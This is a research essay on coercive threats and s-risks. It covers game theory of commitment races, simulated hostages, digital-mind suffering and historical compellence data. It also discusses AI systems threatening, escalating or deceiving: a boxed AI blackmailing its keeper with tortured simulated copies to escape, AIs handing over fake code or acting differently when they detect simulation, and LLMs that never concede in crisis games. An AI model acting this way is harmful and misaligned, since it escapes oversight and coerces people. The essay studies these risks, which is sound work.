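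The players in this equilibrium do not bind themselves in advance. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences will want to commit as early as possible, because whoever commits first can force the other to adapt. In Chicken, the winner is the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. If both do it at once, neither can swerve. Suppose each player has a 10% chance of committing before it can see what the other has done. The chance that both commit is 1% however bad a crash would be, so the expected loss now rises with X. At X = 100 it is 1, which is 100 times the figure in the table.

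The commitments need not be greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they differ slightly on what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But that promise would invite its rival to demand more, so each might prefer an unconditional commitment.

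Very high stakes also leave less room for error. If X is 100, a player should stand firm whenever it thinks the other has less than a 1% chance of doing so. If both players put that chance at 0.5%, both will stand firm and crash. Errors of this size seem easy to make, because nobody can learn from experience whether a rival would stand firm in one out of two hundred of the gravest crises.

A power may also care about later disputes. Fearon notes that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way, and that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subdue. Suppose standing firm earns each player a reputation worth R, whatever the other does. Each then stands firm with probability (1 + R)/X. If X is 10 and R is 4, each stands firm half the time, and the chance of a crash is 25%, up from 1% when R is 0. If the value of a reputation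 grows in line with the stakes, raising the stakes no longer makes crashes very rare.

Some agents may want the other side to lose. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists properties that could make AI systems more likely to start or escalate conflicts, including spite, a preference for frustrating what others want, and vengefulness, which is spite towards those who seem to have wronged the system. A taste for risk might have a similar effect, since conflict makes outcomes less certain. If spite leads each player in Chicken to count half of the other's loss as its own gain, and half of the other's gain as its own loss, each becomes three times as likely to stand firm, and crashes become nine times as common.

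X covers only the harm that the players mind. Treating that as all the harm is the most important assumption for suffering risks. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) point out that a conflict that looks bad to us might not be bad by the standards of the AGIs (artificial general intelligences, meaning AIs with broadly human abilities or better) fighting it. The players would then have no reason to grow more cautious as the victims' suffering increased.

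Suppose North loses N in a crash and South loses S, and South's loss comes entirely from its concern for the victims. In equilibrium, each side stands firm just often enough to leave the other indifferent between standing firm and yielding, so North stands firm with probability 1/S and South with probability 1/N. Crashes happen with probability 1/(N × S). If South counts the victims' suffering in full, the expected suffering is S/(N × S), or 1/N, which falls as North's own loss grows. If North threatened something a thousand times worse, this figure would not change, because crashes would become a thousand times rarer. But if South counts only a hundredth of the suffering, the expected amount is a hundred times higher.

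These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Real powers do not decide at random whether to back down, and one side often yields predictably. But the calculations show that large stakes alone are not a reason to expect restraint, especially when most of the harm falls on someone else.

### Whether AI systems could see disaster coming

Unlike human negotiators, AI systems might be able to see how a rival makes decisions by inspecting its code. This could remove much of the uncertainty that causes threats to fail, and bring the two sides closer to predicting each other perfectly, in which case no threat would need to be carried out.

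Research on programs that can read each other's code gives some reason for hope. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They found that programs cooperated more when they could learn more about one another. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton address the problem of private information in Fearon's account. Their model lets agents set conditions for revealing what they know, so an honest agent need not simply hand its secrets to a rival.

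Running a copy of an AI could also make it easier to trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a saver deciding whether to let a company's AI manage $100,000. The company may have told the AI to steal the money. If the saver can pay $7,000 to run a copy of the AI first, the two can reach an equilibrium in which the saver gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. A target could use the same method to check whether a threatener would leave it alone after one payment. Paying would then spare the victims, but it would also make extortion more profitable.

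The results are less reassuring for contests like Chicken. Kovařík and colleagues show that if one side always simulates the other, the equilibrium with random crashes disappears, and so does the outcome that favours the simulating side. The simulated side can stand firm, knowing that the other will see this and yield. Being easy to read is therefore an advantage, and each side has a reason not to look at the other. A commenter under *Research priorities for preventing threats* argues that in extortion, too, a threatener could commit to its threat whatever the target had resolved, and make that believable by refusing to read the target's code. The target could do the same with a commitment never to give in, and the threat would then be carried out.

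The model also assumes that the side running the simulation always does what is best for itself once it knows what the other side will do. That rules out carrying out a failed threat at a loss, which is the behaviour that needs explaining. So the model can show how prediction helps agents who would back down, but not how it affects agents who have made themselves unable to back down.

Inspection may be difficult in practice as well. Kovařík and colleagues note that an agent could hand over fake code, or change its code after sharing it. A capable AI might also notice that it was in a simulation and behave differently. Language models already show some skill at reasoning about code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of this skill using programs that play games. But reading a short program is much easier than predicting a huge neural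 network that even its developers do not understand.

Relations between AI systems and humans could be worse than relations among AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's framework to conflict between AI systems and humans and expects bargaining to fail unusually often. AI systems' abilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. Rapid gains in those abilities would make it hard for either side to promise that today's terms will last. The two sides may also lack shared limits on how to fight, such as sparing cities, because an AI might have no cities of its own to protect.

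Whether transparency helps therefore depends heavily on timing. Two systems that inspect each other before binding themselves can discover that their demands are incompatible and choose new ones. If they bind themselves first, they may only learn of the conflict when it is too late to avoid it. Software could make binding commitments quick and easy, since a developer or an AI could write one into a successor, while checking a rival's code might take much longer. The danger would be greatest while AI systems could make commitments faster than others could verify them.

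## Who would be harmed, and on what scale

How much suffering a threat would cause if carried out depends on who the victims are. A threatener might harm the target's own people, a population it already rules, animals, or simulated minds it had created as hostages.

### People and animals

A power usually cares most about its own people, but it also defends them. A threatener would have to get past those defences and would then face retaliation, and it could not hurt more people than the target has. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, describe a future in which this protection could weaken. If some of a country's people were digital minds (minds that run on computers), software piracy could amount to kidnapping. A thief could run copies of them abroad, beyond their government's reach, while the originals remained at home.

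Captive populations are easier to hurt because the threatener already controls them. North can mistreat South's co-religionists without invading anyone. But captives usually work and pay taxes, so North would lose something by ruining their lives. Bostrom and Shulman worry that demand for cheap labour could lead an unusually compliant digital mind to copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Such a population would be a huge supply of possible hostages, even though nobody had created it for that purpose. If its members were already badly off, an offer to treat them better for a fee would be as hard to classify as the sale of the caged bird.

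The case that animals can suffer is stronger than the case that simulated minds can, and threatening animals requires no simulation. Bostrom and Shulman think that dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows, among others, are more likely than not to be conscious. But most states accept the slaughter of animals on today's scale, and few would give up territory to protect them. A threat to make animals suffer would only sway the minority who care a great deal about them, and land and feed would limit how many animals anyone could threaten.

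None of these groups is large enough on Earth to produce suffering several orders of magnitude beyond today's, but simulated minds might be. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. One millionth of that would be 10¹⁹, more than a billion times the number of people alive today. The argument's third premise, that executed threats could cause an s-risk, therefore depends mostly on simulated minds, unless people and animals first spread to very many planets.

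### Where the idea of simulated hostages comes from

In a puzzle that the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2004, a villain called Dr Evil learns that somebody has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr Evil cannot tell from his experience which of the two he is. Elga argued that Dr Evil should think both equally likely and surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

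Stuart Armstrong's 2010 thought experiment makes an AI the threatener. In Slate Star Codex's retelling, a superintelligent AI is locked in a box, where it can only compute and talk. It tells its keeper that it is simulating a million conscious copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. The keeper replies that he doesn't care about copies of himself. The AI then explains that it created the copies five minutes ago and that they are all having this same conversation, so he may be one of them. If he thinks he is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, he should put the chance that he is outside the box at about one in a million.

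The AI's first attempt relies on compassion and its second on self-preservation, so the second could work even on somebody who cared about nobody else. But an AI that knew its keeper only through a text terminal would probably lack the information to copy him. If it could copy him accurately, it could also predict how he would respond to the threat, and if he would switch it off, it would have no reason to threaten him. It is also hard to see how the trick would work on a government, where many people make decisions by following set procedures.

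In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the victims no longer have to resemble the target. Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. An AI might simulate people in detail to study human psychology and then delete them, or it might threaten to mistreat simulated minds to blackmail somebody outside. Three years later, Sotala and Gloor included mind crime among the suffering risks that a superintelligence could bring about. Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025), described in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics what duties do we owe a sentient digital mind*, uses the term more broadly, for any abuse, exploitation or suffering of digital minds. Much of the concern about mind crime is therefore about exploitation and carelessness, and would remain even if nobody ever used simulated minds as hostages.

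A threat against simulated minds can cause suffering only if such minds can suffer. For the threat to work, its target must believe that they can suffer, care about them, and not think the threat is a bluff.

### Whether simulated minds could suffer

Bostrom and Shulman hold that consciousness depends on carrying out the right computations, and that silicon could do this as well as neurons can. If so, a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and some AI systems built differently might be too. They also think that running the same program twice would produce twice as much experience, and that a faster computer would fit the same experience into less time. This is why the possible scale of harm is so large. They hold all of these views tentatively.

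Bostrom and Shulman also describe how an AI could meet the behavioural tests scientists use for pain in animals. A learning system could control a virtual animal whose damage sensors lower the system's reward. It would learn to avoid damage, protect an injured limb if that helped, and look for virtual painkillers. Bostrom and Shulman admit that the system might do all this and still lack some crucial internal feature. But they argue that evolution also produced animal minds by selecting for what worked, so they would not be too surprised if other kinds of optimisation produced similar features.

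In 2026 the dispute became a public argument between AI companies. In January, Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude, in which it wrote, "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient," meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Anthropic thought the question was open enough to justify some caution. In September, the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2026) replied in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that companies must not train them to act as though they do.

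Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Claude then tells people the same thing. Part of Suleyman's case is that this is circular, and he seems to be right, so we can learn very little about Claude's inner life from its own remarks. But discounting evidence that a system can suffer does not show that it cannot.

Suleyman's other main argument is that consciousness is very likely biological. Drawing on the neuroscientist Anil Seth, he argues that experience probably evolved to help organisms stay alive, and that language models have no body to keep stable and no drive to survive. This counts more clearly against suffering in today's chatbots than against suffering in every mind that a computer could run. An emulation of a whole brain and body would copy the processes that keep an organism stable. The two sides disagree about whether copying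 those processes is enough for consciousness or whether only a living thing can have it. Suleyman concedes that the science of consciousness is not settled.

Whether simulated minds can suffer is uncertain, so an estimate should neither assume that they can nor rule it out. Someone who puts the chance at one in four should divide the expected suffering by four. That matters a good deal when comparing this risk with others, but it makes little difference to an estimate that starts with 10¹⁹ victims.

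### Belief, bluffs and fakes

A target acts on what it believes about the victims, and its belief may be wrong in either direction.

| | Target believes the minds can suffer | Target does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The minds can suffer | The threat may work, and carrying it out hurts them | The threat has little force, but carrying it out would still hurt them |
| The minds cannot suffer | The threat may work, but there are no victims | The threat has little force, and there are no victims |

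If the minds cannot suffer but the target believes that they can, the threatener might still extort a great deal. The target would lose resources that it could have spent on something good, but nobody would be tortured. If everyone came to share Suleyman's view, threats against simulated minds would become much less effective, whether or not the view was true. But if it were false, people would also see less reason to prevent digital minds from suffering in other ways, such as through neglect or overwork.

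Belief matters only if the target also cares about the victims. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever their minds run on. Someone who accepted this would care as much about the torture of a simulated person as about the torture of a neighbour. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) discusses digital minds that could matter even more, because they could have stronger interests than any human or a higher moral status. It mentions the philosopher Shelly Kagan's proposal that an interest, such as avoiding a certain amount of suffering, should count for more in a being of higher status. A target who agreed would give up more to protect each victim.

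The target also has to decide whether the victims exist. A family dealing with kidnappers can ask for proof that the hostage is alive, but it is less clear what would count as proof for a simulated hostage. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could have full access to a private computer, report any crime it found there, and then erase its other memories of the visit. They add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Even a perfect inspection would reveal only which program was running, so it would not settle a disagreement about whether such a program could suffer.

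This gives a threatener that wants only the ransom a reason to use fakes. A program that acts out suffering without feeling any would work just as well, provided the target cannot tell the difference. It might also be cheaper to run, and third parties might punish the threatener less if they later learned that the suffering was fake.

Baumann's button example gives a rough idea of how common fakes could become. Bob should pay Alice $1,000 whenever he thinks the chance of losing his $10,000 is above one in ten. Suppose he cares as much about some simulated victims as about the $10,000, and threateners always carry out their threats if he refuses. If he cannot tell real victims from fakes, he should keep paying until more than nine in ten threats are fake. Threateners could therefore use many fakes before targets stopped taking them seriously, and most executed threats would then hurt nobody.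 If one in ten executed threats involved real minds, and there was a one in four chance that such minds could suffer, the expected suffering would be a fortieth of the suffering threatened.

One reason the true reduction might be smaller is that a convincing imitation of suffering might involve real suffering. Bostrom and Shulman discuss digital actors who play characters in pain. They find this acceptable if the actor is well, but warn that a form of "method acting" could create a character inside the actor's mind that really suffers while the actor is untroubled. The more closely a performance has to resemble suffering, the greater this risk may be. The threatener might not know whether it had created a victim, and if it was indifferent, it would have little reason to find out.

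The other reason is that targets can respond to fakes. If they began to demand evidence, threateners with fakes would drop out, and the remaining threats would be more likely to involve real minds. Suspicion might therefore make threats rarer but more dangerous to ignore. Fakes could also make threats more common, because a faked threat might take so few resources to carry out.

### How a small share of resources could spoil the future

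In a footnote to Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that executed threats use up 1% of all resources. On that assumption, if bad things count as heavily as good things, even worst-case threats would lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bad things count 100 times as heavily, the future would be worse than nothing.

The arithmetic is simple. Let x be the share of resources that goes into executed threats, and let w be how heavily bads count compared with goods. If all the other resources go to the best possible use, the value of the future is

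(1 − x) − wx

where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is as good as extinction. The value falls to zero when x = 1 / (1 + w).

| How heavily bads count (w) | Value if 1% goes into executed threats | Share that brings the value to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% |

The future is probably less robust than it looks if we assume that everything else goes perfectly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives and s-risks are set aside, the future is worth about 5–10% of what it could be. If the other 99% of resources achieved only 7% of their potential, a weight of about seven would bring the total to zero.

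But the phrase "worst-case threats" makes the future look more fragile, because it implies that every unit of resources in an executed threat does as much harm as possible. A threatener only has to do something the target dislikes. If Annie thought that worshipping Bob's god was the worst thing in the world, Bob could threaten to build temples, and nobody would suffer if he did. In a comment on MacAskill's summary, a reader asks whether blackmail would still be bad on average if there were moral truths and people became good at judging how likely their own views were to be right. That may be a fair point about temples, but it has less force for threats to cause suffering because, as Sotala and Gloor argue, enormous suffering is something to avoid under nearly all plausible value systems.

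Moorhouse and MacAskill do not estimate the share of resources that executed threats would use. The button example shows that 1% is at least possible. In that example, pressing the button costs Alice 5% of her wealth. If a power that owned half of everything made one threat on those terms, with a 30% chance of having to carry it out, the expected share would be 0.75%. But the example is not evidence that a real power would risk 5% of its wealth, and a threatener with a cheaper way to cause harm could risk much less.

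### How the result depends on the moral view

The formula treats value as unlimited, so that twice the resources can do twice as much good. Many people think value has a limit, and that a wonderful civilisation around one star might already have most of the value of the best possible future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that how much these people should worry about losing a small share of the universe depends on whether they subtract bads from goods before applying the limit or count each separately.

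The essay compares a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad. Suppose each unit of good closes half of the remaining gap to a limit of 1, and each unit of bad does the same towards −1. Five units of good are then worth 0.969, and ten are worth 0.999. If we subtract the bad from the good first, the first future has nine units of good, worth 0.998, so it is slightly better than the second. If we value the good and bad separately, the first future is worth 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, so it is much worse.

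Counting goods and bads separately makes the future extremely fragile. If a good society around one star takes us at least halfway to the upper limit, and bads count as heavily as goods, then one star's worth of bads takes us at least halfway to the lower limit. Humanity could possibly reach about 10²² stars, so spoiling one part in 10²² would be enough to prevent a "mostly-great future", defined in the essay as one worth more than 0.5.

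Moorhouse and MacAskill go through the main combinations, assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Is there an upper limit on value? | How do goods and bads combine? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Together, with bads not much heavier | A mostly-great future |
| Yes | Together, with bads much heavier | Not a mostly-great future |
| Yes | Separately, with a lower limit at least as far from zero | Worth nothing at best |
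| Yes | Separately, with no lower limit or a far deeper one | Probably worse than nothing |
| No | Bads not much heavier | Uncertain |
| No | Bads much heavier | Not a mostly-great future |

The result is uncertain more because trade may achieve little than because of threats. If there is no upper limit on how good a future can be, a great future needs most of the universe's resources to go to one very specific use, and people who want different uses may find little to trade.

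Only one combination in the table makes a mostly-great future likely even if threats are executed, and *No Easy Eutopia* finds it rather implausible. A future could contain a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to offset them. If goods and bads cancel before the limit applies, adding one good society around a single star would change that future from no better than extinction to mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, and that we should try hard to prevent them even if that requires some sacrifice.

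The conclusion seems stronger for some of these views than for others. If one part in 10²² is enough to spoil the future, almost anything could spoil it, including a single cruel ruler on one planet or an unnoticed accident. Preventing threats would then make little difference to the chance of a mostly-great future unless people also prevented nearly every other source of suffering. Preventing threats would matter more on its own if value has no limits and bads count perhaps ten or a hundred times as heavily as goods, because every reduction in the share of resources that goes to bads would then make a noticeable difference.

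### How large a threat a threatener would choose

All of this assumes that threateners would threaten on a vast scale, even though, as Baumann noted, larger threats cost more to carry out.

A small extension of the button example shows what their choice might depend on. Suppose Alice always demands $1,000 and always carries out her threat if Bob refuses, and that carrying it out costs her 5% of the harm she threatens. She does not know what fraction of the harm Bob would count as his own loss, and she thinks every fraction from none to all is equally likely.

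If Bob is sure she means it, he refuses only when the harm matters less to him than $1,000. A threat of $10,000 then fails one time in ten, and a threat of $100,000 fails one time in a hundred. Suppose instead that he finds larger threats harder to believe. He is sure about the $10,000 threat, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that she would carry out a $100,000 threat and a 1% chance that she would carry out a $1,000,000 threat. He then refuses one time in ten for all three threats.

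| Harm threatened | Alice's average gain if Bob believes her | Alice's average gain if belief falls with size | Average harm if belief falls with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $850 | $850 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $940 | $400 | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $949 | −$4,100 | $100,000 |

When Bob believes Alice, the extra cost does not deter her, because a larger threat fails less often. For the same reason, the average harm stays at $1,000 in every row. When Bob finds larger threats less believable, Alice does best with the smallest of the three, and the other two cause far more harm on average. That is because Bob misjudges her. If she carried out the larger threats only as often as he expected, the average harm would again be $1,000 in every row. In this model, the worst case occurs when a threatener intends to carry out an enormous threat and the target mistakes it for a bluff.

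*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* discusses an extreme form of the same question about belief, a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. A man in the street asks for $5 and threatens something unimaginably terrible if he doesn't get it. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if your concern grows in proportion to the number of victims, then even without a weapon or any actual victims, he can always name a number so large that a one in a trillion chance seems worth $5 to avoid.

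A target could protect itself from absurd threats by putting a limit on how bad it considers any outcome to be. A tiny chance of the worst possible outcome might then matter less to it than $5. But *No Easy Eutopia* rejects lower limits on value, because a world already close to the limit could become vastly worse while the value assigned to it hardly fell. A target that accepted such a limit would be almost indifferent to whether an atrocity was large or a thousand times larger.

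Another solution is to let belief in a threat fall at least as fast as the claimed harm grows, as Bob's does in the table. This seems reasonable when the threat comes from a stranger in the street, since anybody can name a large number and very few people could carry out the threat. It is less reassuring when the threat comes from a rival power that visibly has the computers to run an enormous number of minds. Such a rival would have little reason to claim more than it could plausibly do, and its target could not dismiss the threat just because the number was large.

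## The record of coercion among states, hostage-takers and AI models

Nobody has carried out a threat on the scale that worries s-risk researchers, so any estimate of how often that might happen has to start from smaller cases. States threaten each other with war, governments use refugees as leverage, kidnappers demand ransoms, and AI models now play crisis games against one another. These cases give a rough idea of how often targets refuse, but there is much less evidence on how often threateners then carry out their threats.

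### Military threats between states

Political scientists call a threat that demands a change, like North's, "compellent" rather than deterrent. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) draws on earlier datasets, case studies and histories to list 210 compellent threats of military force by one state against another, or about 2.5 a year. The target gave in fully in 87 cases (41.4%). The other 123 include both flat refusals and partial concessions.

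Those are poor odds for a threatener that has committed itself to carrying out its threat. If all these states had been certain to attack after anything less than full compliance, threatening would have been worthwhile on average only when the possible gain was more than 1.4 times the possible loss.

One might expect powerful states to get their way more often, because they can do more harm. Sechser found the opposite.

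| Type of threat | Number of threats | Target complied fully |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener spends more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener spends less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Threatener has nuclear weapons and the target does not | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other nuclear combinations | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener mobilises troops or makes another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

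These raw comparisons don't account for what each state demanded, and powerful states may ask for more. Sechser suggests that targets also have more reason to stand firm against a strong threatener, because they have more at stake in their reputation. This resembles Bob's reluctance to pay Alice if he thinks she will come back.

Nuclear threats have attracted the most study because the harm is so large. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) analysed more than 200 compellent threats and found that states with nuclear weapons were no more successful than others, even against opponents with weaker arsenals. It argues that a threatener's own survival is rarely at stake in such disputes, so opponents doubt that it would accept the consequences of using nuclear weapons. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) is less dismissive. It puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at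 30% and argues that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help in some crises. The disagreement is hard to settle because there are so few cases. Sechser's list has only six successes by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones, and Sechser thinks the threatener plausibly invoked nuclear weapons in only one of them, the Soviet threat to France over Suez in 1956.

If a bigger threat does not work better, threateners have less reason to make enormous ones. But Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation depends on how much a threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. A nuclear attack would bring condemnation and perhaps retaliation. A threatener might lose very little by hurting simulated minds on its own computers, so the nuclear record may not be very reassuring.

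A low success rate does not seem to stop states from trying to coerce each other. Dziubinski (2004) found in *Compellence* that the success rate of compellent threats dropped rapidly after the Second World War and stayed low until 2001, while states kept making them about as often as before.

None of these figures measures how often threats were carried out. Sechser's dataset records whether the threatener used violence and whether the target lost at least 100 people, but the article does not report how often violence followed a refusal. Even that figure could mislead, because states often use force after a refusal for reasons other than carrying out the threat. Austria's leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their ultimatum in 1914 because they wanted a pretext for war. Some observers think the United States would have invaded Iraq in 2003 however Iraq had replied. An army can also often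 take what a threat failed to obtain, as the American-led coalition did when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. North, by contrast, would gain no territory by tormenting South's co-religionists, so the military record probably overstates how often a state would cause harm that brought it nothing.

### Bombing civilians

Bombing cities comes closer to the problem, because it hurts people who have little say in what their government decides. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that killing civilians rarely made a government give in, and that air power worked when it convinced leaders their military strategy would fail. In 2001, Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the idea statistically, using campaigns from 1917 to 1999, and found that a target was more likely to yield if its forces were vulnerable, but that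 how vulnerable its civilians were made no difference.

Both studies leave out threats that worked before any bombs fell. In March 1939, for example, Germany threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president gave up his country that night. A list of air campaigns includes only targets that had not already given in, so it makes the threat of bombing look weaker than it is.

Governments kept bombing civilians for decades even though, as Pape found, it seldom got them what they wanted. They may have misjudged its effect, wanted revenge, or had nothing else to try. Whatever the reason, states can keep using a method of hurting people even when it is ineffective.

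### Refugees and hostages

Refugees are a better parallel than soldiers or enemy civilians because they usually belong to neither the threatener's government nor the target's population. In *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010), Kelly Greenhill identified at least 56 attempts since 1951 to win concessions by creating or threatening to create a flow of refugees. The coercers got at least part of what they wanted in 73% of cases and nearly everything in 57%. By these figures, the method works better than ordinary military threats.

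Greenhill argues that liberal democracies are attractive targets partly because they have promised to protect refugees, so a government that turns them away looks hypocritical. Like the altruists in the earlier examples, these governments are vulnerable because of what they say they care about. But most of them feared the burden on their own services and a political fight at home. They were not paying to spare the refugees, and some paid to keep them out. The study is therefore good evidence that third parties can serve as leverage, but weaker evidence about leverage through compassion. Greenhill also had to infer what the coercers intended, since few governments admit to driving people out for gain, and failed attempts would be easy to miss.

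Hostage-taking depends more directly on concern for the victim. The main dispute is over whether paying encourages more of it. In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and looked for changes in the number of kidnappings over time. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013. These estimates are weakened by the fact that concessions were not made at random, since governments that pay may also have more citizens working in dangerous places. Some concessions may also be missing from the data, because governments often pay in secret and deny it afterwards.

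Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, of the think tank New America, collected 1,185 cases of Westerners taken hostage between 2001 and 2016 for *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017). They found no clear sign that the American policy of refusing concessions protected Americans from kidnapping, but the policy did seem to make captivity more dangerous. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, where several governments reportedly pay ransoms, but only 25% of their American hostages.

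That gap is about the closest measure in the record of what happens to victims when a target refuses, but it is a poor one. The victims who were not freed include some who died, some who escaped and some who are still captive, and some groups may have wanted to kill Americans whatever Washington did.

The two studies could both be right, since refusing to pay may hurt today's hostages while protecting future ones. Suppose that when a government refuses to pay, there are 100 kidnappings and 75 victims who are not freed. If paying raised the number of kidnappings to between 164 and 187 but lowered the share of victims not freed to 19%, there would be 31 to 36 such victims. Paying would look better on that measure, though it would also put more people through captivity and give the kidnappers money for other violence. The figures come from different samples, so this rough calculation is no guide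 to policy, but it shows that concessions can invite more threats without necessarily leading to more harm.

### Threats that leave no record

The success rates above cover only the threats that researchers could find. A small country may do what its neighbour wants without waiting for a demand, and a government that receives one may comply the same day and never mention it. Targets ignore some threats, which are then forgotten, and leaders drop others because they expect a refusal. Sechser points out that the standard datasets on disputes and crises can miss both the most successful threats and those that had no effect. Sechser's own dataset includes only threats with an explicit demand, and contemporary news reports cover more than 90% of its cases, so it probably contains few private threats.

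Missing cases can change the estimated success rate considerably. If Sechser's list omits one successful threat for every one it includes, the true rate would be 59%, not 41%. If it omits no successes but leaves out 60 threats that targets ignored, the true rate would be 32%.

Selection may also explain why powerful states' threats appear to fail so often. The targets most afraid of these states give in before any threat is made, which leaves the stubborn ones in the data. In that case, the low success rate of nuclear states would reflect which disputes reached open threats, and would be weak evidence of how frightening nuclear weapons are.

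Archives can recover some of what newspapers missed. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every compellent threat and military mobilisation by an American president since 1970. Its results challenge the idea that costlier signals simply work better, which the table's figures for shows of force might suggest. Success rates also depend on how outcomes are coded. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which covers 1895 to 1985, counts compromise as an outcome between success and failure, whereas a simple success rate treats a target that gave up half of what the threatener wanted the same as one that gave up nothing.

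Successful threats that go unrecorded matter less for estimates of suffering, because nobody gets hurt when a target quietly gives in. Wars and massacres are much harder to hide than capitulations, so the share of past threats that ended in harm is probably lower than a list of known threats suggests. Harm to simulated victims might not leave the same evidence, since a power could inflict it on a private computer without outsiders noticing.

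### Two great powers, several or one

Scholars have long disagreed about which distribution of power is safest. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964 that two great powers were safest, because each can concentrate on the other and neither depends so heavily on an ally that the ally can drag it into a war. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the same year that several were safer. Five powers form ten pairs, while two form only one, so each government has more possible partners and less attention to spare for any single quarrel. The larger number of pairs is less reassuring when the concern is threats, because bargaining can fail in any of them.

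Later tests did not settle the matter. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared the concentration of power among the major states with the amount of war between them from 1820 to 1965. Greater concentration was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth.

The third case is the period after the Cold War, when only one superpower remained. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) notes that the first two decades of this period made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the time the country had spent at war. It disputes the view of some scholars who expected the period to be unusually peaceful because nobody could hope to challenge the United States. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) concludes that, despite American dominance, the country's attempts to coerce other states between 1991 and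 2018 failed as often as they succeeded.

This literature applies poorly to threats to create suffering. The modern record has one long contest between two superpowers and one period with a single superpower. Nuclear weapons arrived almost as that contest began, so nobody can separate their effect from the effect of the number of superpowers. The studies also count wars and deaths in battle, but extortion could be common even in a world with few wars.

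More importantly, a sole superpower is not a singleton. The United States could not stop Iraq or Serbia from defying it, and it still had dozens of independent states to threaten. In Sechser's data, only 20 of the 242 pairings of threatener and target were between two major powers, while 114 had a major power threatening a minor one. Most military threats have gone from strong states to weak ones or between weak states. Going from five great powers to one would leave nearly all of those relationships in place unless the remaining power also took control of every other state.

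### AI models in simulated crises

Experiments with AI models avoid some of the problems of the historical record. Researchers can run the same crisis many times, record every threat and read each side's reasoning. The models may also resemble the systems that might one day bargain for rival powers, though nobody knows how closely.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Their developers have since replaced all three models. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

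Threats mostly provoked the other side. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including raising alerts as well as firing weapons, for which the opponent's response was observable. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of those that used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) or went further. The 25% is not comparable with Sechser's 41.4%, because de-escalating for a turn is different from meeting a demand. Eight of the 30 options open to the models were concessions of various sizes, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. At most, a model used less force.

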